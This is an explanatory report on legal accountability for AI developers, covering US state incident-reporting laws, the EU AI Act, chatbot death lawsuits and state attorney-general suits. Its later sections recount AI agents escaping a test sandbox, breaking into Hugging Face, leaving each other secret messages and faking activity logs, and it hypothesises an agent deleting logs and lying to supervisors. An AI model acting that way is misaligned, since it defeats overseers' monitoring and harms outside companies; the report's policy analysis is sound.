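# Accountability for AI developers: incident reporting, lawsuits and the roles of the states and the federal government

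## What does accountability for AI developers mean, and which mechanisms provide it?

Accountability for AI developers means that companies that build advanced AI must answer to someone else for what their systems do. In the United States, four mechanisms of very different strength provide it: duties to report incidents to a government, lawsuits by injured people, investigations and lawsuits by public officials, and voluntary promises by companies. Most of the law involved is state law. Legislators wrote some of it specifically for AI, and the rest is older law on injuries, defective products and deceptive business practices, which courts have only begun to apply to chatbots and autonomous software.

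### A death and a break-in

On 14 October 2026 a Lebanese couple, Charbel Habib and Soha Samaha, sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in a California court over the death of their 15-year-old son Mathias, who had taken his own life in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the parents' account. They say Mathias used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years, began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January, and on 30 March asked it directly about ending his life. They allege that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died. They want damages, as well as restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December, it was still unclear whether the law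 could hold the company responsible for such deaths.

The other event took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the environment's controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers.

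Three questions help to compare the two cases: who learns of the event, who pays for it, and who can order a change.

The Habibs' grievance is largely about the first. In July, even OpenAI was late to learn that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reconstructs the sequence from a talk by OpenAI. The company found out when it asked to have its credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. The public learned of OpenAI's part from a notice the company posted on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

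Whoever suffers a loss bears it unless a court ruling or a settlement makes someone else pay. Hugging Face has identifiable costs and could, at least in principle, sue to recover them. People whom the escaped agents put at risk but who lost nothing have no costs to recover.

A judge can order OpenAI to test or release its models differently, which neither the Habibs nor Hugging Face can do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for such an order on 16 November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

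A lawsuit can resolve one of these matters without resolving the others. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a platform for role-play with chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024. Fortune (2025) notes that she sued well before the first suit against OpenAI over a death. The two companies later settled her case and another over the death of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta. They admitted no liability and disclosed no terms, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. The families may have received compensation, but outsiders cannot tell from the settlements what went wrong or whether either company agreed to change anything.

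### The four mechanisms

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell a government body when something has gone wrong. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They define an incident as any event that caused harm or could have done so, and call one that caused no harm a near miss. Governments collect reports either to prevent accidents or to hold somebody responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two aims favour opposite designs. For example, a technician who expects a fine has little reason to report a mistake voluntarily.

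In July 2025, China and the European Union appeared to be the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A report does not by itself require a developer to pay anyone. Its consequences depend on whether the office that receives it can publish the information, audit the company or take regulatory action, or can only keep the report on file.

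In a private lawsuit, someone who has suffered a loss asks a court to make the developer pay. The plaintiff (the person suing) can obtain the developer's internal documents through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A suit can therefore reveal facts as well as win compensation. But plaintiffs, such as a grieving family, can choose to settle and have no obligation to wait for a public trial.

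A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue without an injured client. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI "in the public interest", asking a court to stop the company's alleged practices and end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right or interest of the whole community. The money at stake includes civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, and disgorgement, which is the surrender of profits made through misconduct (PPC Land, 2026). Attorneys general can also issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, before they sue. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued one for OpenAI's records of the July intrusion.

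Voluntary promises are the weakest of the four mechanisms, since a company can usually drop them when they become inconvenient. They include published safety policies, pledges of money or computing power, and invitations to outside reviewers. When California sued, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to such steps, including the technical and independent reports the company had published since July.

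A broken promise can still have legal consequences if the company used it to reassure customers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states that sued in October cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of a façade of safety. If judges accept that argument, deception law will give voluntary commitments some force. It may also make companies' lawyers more cautious about approving commitments, since states would have less to cite against a developer that had promised nothing.

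### Rules before harm and liability after it

Some of these mechanisms apply before anyone gets hurt. One example is Utah's HB 286, a bill that died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House wrote to oppose it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and earn at least $500 million a year to publish a safety plan. Incident reports would have gone to a state office within 15 days. Developers of widely used chatbots that minors can access would also have needed a child protection plan. A company that missed the deadline for its safety plan would have broken the law even if its model never injured anyone.

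Liability applies after someone has been harmed. A court examines what the defendant did, decides whether it caused the plaintiff's injury, and sets any damages. Legislators do not have to foresee the accident, which is a considerable advantage because AI changes quickly. The drawback is that nobody can recover damages until they have been harmed, and they must then prove what caused the harm. Liability can also prevent harm, but only because developers who expect to pay damages may take more care.

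Near misses show why a legal system might want both liability and mandatory reporting. California's complaint alleges that agents slipped out of OpenAI's control more than 80 times in tests, a count that the company itself gave to the attorney general. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. If an agent escapes but causes no harm, nobody has a claim for damages. Nobody outside the company may learn of the escape unless a rule requires the developer to report it or an official happens to ask.

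Reporting duties belong partly to both categories, because the obligation exists in advance but an event has to trigger it. So do court orders, because a judge looks at past conduct and then directs what the company must do next. But an order binds only the defendant. Pusateri objected that California had singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection may or may not help OpenAI in court. But if he is right about the other laboratories, it is a reason to want a statute as well, because a statute covers every developer above its threshold.

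### The vocabulary of a lawsuit

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, brought several tort claims against OpenAI. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. Lawyers plead several claims together because a judge may dismiss one and keep another.

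Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it makes the defendant liable for the harm that results. What the defendant knew beforehand matters a good deal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A victim of the July break-in who sued for negligence would probably start with those signs.

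Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Product liability makes a seller responsible for a defective design, a manufacturing flaw or a missing warning. Plaintiffs can often bring a product liability claim under either strict liability or negligence, but in a chatbot case the court must first accept that the chatbot is a product. A wrongful-death claim is a suit by relatives or an estate over a death caused by another party's fault or product.

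Damages are the money a court awards to the plaintiff. A single award may matter little to a large company. A California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman for the mental harm she suffered from using Instagram and YouTube as a child. Meta, which owns Instagram, earns that much in less than an hour, based on The Nation's figure of roughly $165 million in daily profit. But thousands of similar plaintiffs are waiting, and the total could be much larger.

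An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A settlement is an agreement that ends a case without a judgment, usually in return for payment, so it leaves no ruling for later courts to follow.

Anyone with a suitable injury can bring a tort claim, but individuals can generally sue over a breach of a statute only if the legislature has granted them a private right of action. Utah's HB 286 would have granted whistleblowers this right. If a statute doesn't grant it, enforcement depends on public officials and their budgets.

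### State and federal law

Each American state has its own legislature and courts, as does the federal government. Tort law is almost entirely state law, and judges have built up much of it case by case. State courts can hear nearly any kind of dispute, while federal courts mainly hear cases under federal law and larger disputes between parties from different states or countries. In the second kind of case, federal courts apply state tort law, so a family's claim can be decided under state law even if a federal court hears it.

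One murder-suicide has led to lawsuits in both state and federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions about her. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let both continue on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's.

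Courts can limit such duplication within one system. California's Judicial Council has joined state-court cases from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego in a single San Francisco proceeding, according to *Case Update*, an announcement by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits. That proceeding excludes the federal cases, such as the thirty complaints over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported in September. It also excludes the attorneys general of Florida and the eight states that sued in October, who are pressing many of the same claims in nine state courts. A judge in Iowa does not have to follow a ruling by a judge in Montana, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another.

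Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left generally applicable law in place, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep more protective ones. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump's December 2025 executive order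 against state AI laws, which is not a statute, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

### Timeline, 2024 to November 2026

- October 2024: Megan Garcia files the first chatbot death suit, against Character.AI and Google.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.
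- 26 August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI in San Francisco.
- 6 November 2025: Lawyers file seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides, Fortune (2025) reports.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- 1 January 2026: California's reporting law for frontier developers takes effect.
- 1 June 2026: Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI.
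- 21 July 2026: OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- 14 October 2026: Eight more states sue OpenAI, and the Habib family files on the same day.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

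## Which incidents must a frontier developer report, to whom and how fast?

Three American states require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents to the government. California was the first, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 followed on 6 July. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader reporting duty.

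The state laws share one short list of reportable incidents, nearly all of which involve an injury or a disaster that has already happened. A laboratory whose most capable model was stolen would usually have nothing to report until somebody got hurt.

### Who must report

Every frontier developer, including one that has only begun to train its first frontier model, must report incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run toward the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report incidents involving a frontier model even if it uses the model only inside the company.

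A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

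In California and Illinois, the civil penalty for failing to report an incident applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue must also report incidents, but the penalty sections don't cover it if it fails to. This is odd for laws about dangerous capabilities, because a company can train a very capable model before it has many customers.

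The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold carries "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers of such models to report serious incidents.

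### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The definition has four limbs, and an event has to fit at least one:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model responds.
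- **Catastrophe:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two conditions discussed below.

The provisions on model weights and loss of control therefore apply only if someone is actually injured or killed. A single minor injury is enough. None of the three statutes defines "loss of control", so a developer has to decide for itself whether a misbehaving model escaped its control or merely worked badly.

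The catastrophe limb depends on a longer definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
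- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some harm even on that scale, such as harm from information the model supplied that was already public in similar form, and harm from lawful federal government activity.

Property damage alone can satisfy the catastrophe category, although a fall in a company's share value doesn't count. It is unclear whether the actual harm must reach catastrophic scale. Suppose an autonomous cyberattack could foreseeably have caused $2 billion in damage, but defenders stopped it at $20 million. On one reading, the risk materialised and harm resulted, so the developer must report. On the other, a risk of billion-dollar damage materialises only when billion-dollar damage occurs. The second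 reading follows the wording more closely, but it means a state would receive a report under this category only after the damage had become too large to hide.

Only the deception provision covers events in which nobody has been harmed, and its wording is narrow. The model must deceive its own developer, so lies to a customer or an outside company don't count. The deception must also serve to defeat controls or monitoring. A model that falsely claims to have finished a task has deceived its developer, but not necessarily in a way that meets this second requirement.

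The first of the two conditions is that the behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Laboratories deliberately run experiments to elicit deception, and without this exclusion they would have to report the ones that succeeded. But the exclusion covers only evaluations with that purpose, so a developer cannot rely on it if a model deceives its monitors during a test of coding or hacking skills. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in cybersecurity tests.

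The other condition is that the model must act in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes specify no baseline for the increase and no way to measure it. For example, if a coding agent deletes its activity logs during routine work, rather than in a test, and then tells its supervisors that the logs are intact, it has used deception to subvert monitoring. Its developer could still conclude that deleting the logs did not make a catastrophe materially more likely, and so file no report. The state could dispute that conclusion only if it learned about the logs from someone else.

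### Deadlines, offices and penalties

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours and specify more precisely when that period begins. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), it begins when the developer learns enough to have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

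Suppose engineers find convincing evidence of an incident at nine on a Monday morning and a formal inquiry confirms it on Friday. In Illinois, the report is due by nine on Thursday, before the inquiry ends. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday, which would give it until the Saturday 15 days later. New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), refers to a determination that an incident has occurred "or" a reasonable belief that one has. The earlier date probably counts, since the reasonable-belief trigger would otherwise add nothing.

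All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then notify whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to hurt people, the loss-of-control part of the definition isn't met until someone is hurt, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply unless the model's conduct also meets the deception part. This gap falls when a warning could do the most good, though other laws may require one and most companies would presumably give one anyway.

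Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. These depend on the type of harm and run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

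| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations) | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed over 10^25 operations) |
| **Reportable event** | Critical safety incident, four limbs | Same four limbs | Same four limbs | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
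| **Ordinary deadline** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Imminent danger to life** | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| **Receiving office** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
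| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Authorities bound by the Act's confidentiality rules |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start of reporting duty** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

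A state report is brief. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and the forms must also include a question on whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more. Signatories of the European code must submit an initial report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

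Illinois' start date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which also describes the state as the first to require independent safety audits. Those audits and the duty to publish a framework begin a year after incident reporting. The office that New York's law creates on 1 January 2027 may require more than the statute does. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, a bill tracker's summary, says the office can make rules that add duties such as follow-up reports after an incident.

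The same summary gives New York's penalties, and eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported identical amounts for the version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Illinois's act expressly denies individuals a private right of action, and IRMI notes that New York's does too.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, a $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a court treated ten unreported incidents as ten violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 million in California and $28 million in Illinois. A European fine on a company with €20 billion in turnover could reach €600 million. The state penalties may still have some effect, because a finding that a company hid an incident would help anyone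 suing it over the same event.

### Stolen weights, nobody hurt

A theft of model weights shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose intruders copy the weights of a large frontier developer's unreleased model, the company discovers the theft on a Wednesday, and nobody is injured. The thieves can now run the model indefinitely on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards.

In California, the company does not have to report the theft. Stolen weights don't trigger the duty here because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. The theft doesn't count as a catastrophe either, even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, because the loss has to arise from the model itself doing something on the statutory list, and here humans stole the weights. The company also didn't lose control of the model in a way that injured anyone, or catch the model deceiving it. No report is due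 in New York or Illinois either, so their 72-hour deadline never starts.

In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report by the following Monday. The Code treats the copying-out of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days even if no one is injured. The duty is less certain for a developer that has not signed, which must rely on the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident. The only obvious candidate in that definition is "serious harm to property".

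The result in the American states could change if the model had copied itself out of the developer's systems. Evading the developer's control is on the list of catastrophic conduct, and a model that tricked its monitors to escape would probably meet the deception criterion. The developer would then have until Saturday to report in New York and Illinois, and 15 days in California.

New York originally chose a wider rule. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul first signed required developers to report any "safety incident", which included theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the text published by the New York State Senate, but nobody had to be injured. The theft of a frontier model's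 weights might well have qualified. The amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that definition with California's four categories of incident (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

The narrower rule has some advantages. An injury is easier to identify than an increase in risk, so developers can more easily tell when they must report. A small state office is also less likely to be overwhelmed by reports of minor security failures, and companies that operate nationally benefit from one definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on frontier AI, so the shared template may spread.

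For stolen weights, though, the argument is weak. The developer cannot recall them, and any injury is likely to come later, when the thieves or their customers use the model. By then, the authorities have lost time they could have used to trace the thieves or warn likely targets. The developer may also never learn that a particular attack used its model, so it would have no reason to think the theft caused an injury and may never file a report.

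The state laws apply to such a theft in other ways. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, and California can penalise a company that fails to follow its own framework. If the company had promised security measures it never put in place, the theft could lead to a penalty even though the company had no duty to report it. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers also has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident, under which an incident involving model weights qualifies if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't widen the duty to report.

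California has no built-in process for revisiting the gap. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it doesn't have to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office and Illinois' emergency agency can use their annual reports to recommend changes to any part of their states' acts.

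### One suicide after conversations with a chatbot

The frontier laws almost certainly don't require a developer to report a single suicide that follows conversations with its chatbot. The category for model weights doesn't cover such a death. The catastrophe category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or enormous property damage, and covers weapons, autonomous crimes and escapes from control. Even a hundred suicides would not obviously qualify, because they would arise from separate conversations rather than "a single incident". The deception category covers deception of the developer, not of the user.

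That leaves loss of control, for which one death is enough. The statutes list it alongside stolen weights and subverted monitoring, which suggests that it means a model its developer can no longer direct or stop. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide fits that description less well if it runs inside the company's own product, where the company can change it or switch it off. A family could still argue, with some appeal to ordinary language, that the company lost control because the chatbot did this despite its safety training. No developer is likely to report a suicide as loss of control unless a regulator or a court adopts that wider reading.

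The 24-hour rule doesn't cover a user who says he intends to kill himself, because his danger, though imminent, is not in itself a critical safety incident. On the usual reading of "loss of control", SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to alert anyone about Mathias Habib. Relatives can submit a report, since all three states must accept reports from the public, but the receiving office must review only those that developers send.

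European law is more favourable to reporting here. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death, so one death is enough. Under the Code, a developer has ten days to report after becoming aware of its model's involvement, though that involvement may be disputed in any given case.

California deals with suicide risk through a different statute, SB 243, which it enacted in October 2025 and which has applied since 1 January 2026. It was one of more than a dozen new AI laws from that session (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). SB 243 covers operators of companion chatbots, systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It has no threshold for computing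 power or revenue, so it reaches small role-play apps that the frontier laws don't cover. Bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. The maker of a general-purpose assistant might dispute that its product is a companion, but the definition depends on what the system can do, not on how the company markets it.

An operator may let its companion chatbot talk with users only if it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit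 images from them.

SB 243 also requires reports, but annual ones. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office publishes the data on its website. These figures could show whether referrals are rising and how they differ between operators. They will not show how many users died, and a user's death does not start a reporting deadline.

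The right to sue under SB 243 is more immediately useful to families. Someone who suffers an actual injury because an operator violated the law can seek an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The plaintiff must connect the injury to the violation. That might be possible if the operator had no suicide protocol, but a late annual report is unlikely to have injured anyone. SB 53 gives the public no comparable right to sue over a missed incident report.

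### Who can read the reports

The three frontier laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislators said the exemption was needed because the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A detailed account of how a model evaded its monitors, for example, could help someone else do the same. The same exemption covers the summaries of internal-use risk assessments.

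The public gets annual reports with anonymised, combined information. California's begin in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois' by January 2029. Few companies train frontier models, so these reports may contain little detail. If only one developer reports an incident in a given year, officials can hardly describe it usefully without identifying the developer.

Officials can share the reports more freely among themselves. California's emergency office may send them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office must consider passing them to the attorney general, while Illinois' attorney general receives them directly. A developer therefore has to assume its report may reach the one official who can sue it for a penalty. An exemption from public-records requests does not by itself protect a report from discovery in a lawsuit,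 and none of the three reporting provisions grants that immunity.

### Federal reports in place of state ones

SB 53 allows federal incident reporting to replace state reporting. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it complies with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates California law, and a large developer can face the state's penalty. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

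This arrangement spares companies duplicate paperwork and lets the state keep its power to enforce. It differs from preemption because California decides whether the federal standard is good enough. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so state officials might learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to tell them, even though the state could still punish a missed report.

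New York avoids that problem by requiring developers that use the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time. Illinois doesn't require copies, but its conditions for accepting a federal standard are stricter. The standard must also require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois' own.

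## How did the reporting laws perform when AI agents broke into other companies in 2026?

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier reporting law in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. New York's and Illinois' laws probably would not have required a report either, because their definitions are nearly identical. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. Outsiders learned most of what they know about this break-in and similar ones from the companies themselves, a victim that caught the intruder, or independent researchers.

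### Hugging Face, May to August 2026

The trouble at OpenAI began about two months before the attack. Most of the dates below come from Willison's reconstruction. The count of hacking actions comes from Hugging Face. Politico reported it, and legislators received it in the California Assembly's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

- 26 May: Agents that OpenAI is training gain indirect access to the internet for the first time.
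- 4 July: The agents' activity causes an outage inside OpenAI. The company revokes compromised credentials, deletes messages the agents had left for one another, and fixes the software flaw they had used.
- 9 to 13 July: Agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing who was behind it.
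- 20 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realises that its own agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.
- 28 July: OpenAI adds that the agents also used accounts on four other services during the incident.
- 10 August: A California official tells legislators that the law did not require a report.
- 26 August: OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings.

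Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the intrusion to 11 July and reports that OpenAI took roughly ten days to tell the company.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within about a day of connecting it to its agents, sooner than any ordinary statutory deadline would have required. Most of the delay arose because OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing, so a shorter deadline alone would have changed little.

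A duty to report near misses might have mattered more. By 4 July OpenAI knew enough to revoke credentials and delete the agents' messages. If a 72-hour deadline had started then, a report would have been due on 7 July, two days before the start of the hacking that Hugging Face counted. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 19 July, after the attack had ended. It is unclear whether a small state office could have understood such a report and done anything useful in two days.

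OpenAI limited the scope of the outside review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page account by the company and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models. Fortune says OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the review left out May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or the quality of its own investigation, which are the subjects a regulator would probably have asked about first.

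### Why California officials saw no duty to report

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold". According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he also acknowledged that the state knew of the summer's incidents through voluntary public disclosure. His office had since briefed developers on their reporting obligations.

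His conclusion is hard to dispute for three of the law's four grounds for reporting. The grounds covering stolen weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and evade their developer's control, and the statute lists both as catastrophic conduct. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The attack could be reportable only under the looser reading of the catastrophe ground, in which a smaller harm can count if a catastrophe was foreseeable.

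Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A single injury is enough under the loss-of-control provision, but her error makes no difference to this case. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation.

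The deception criterion, which doesn't require an injury, is a closer call. Mission Local, citing METR's findings, reports that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log fairly clearly deceives the people who monitor it.

The exclusion in California's AI law covers an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI described its test as a measure of hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The article itself notes that the models were told to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

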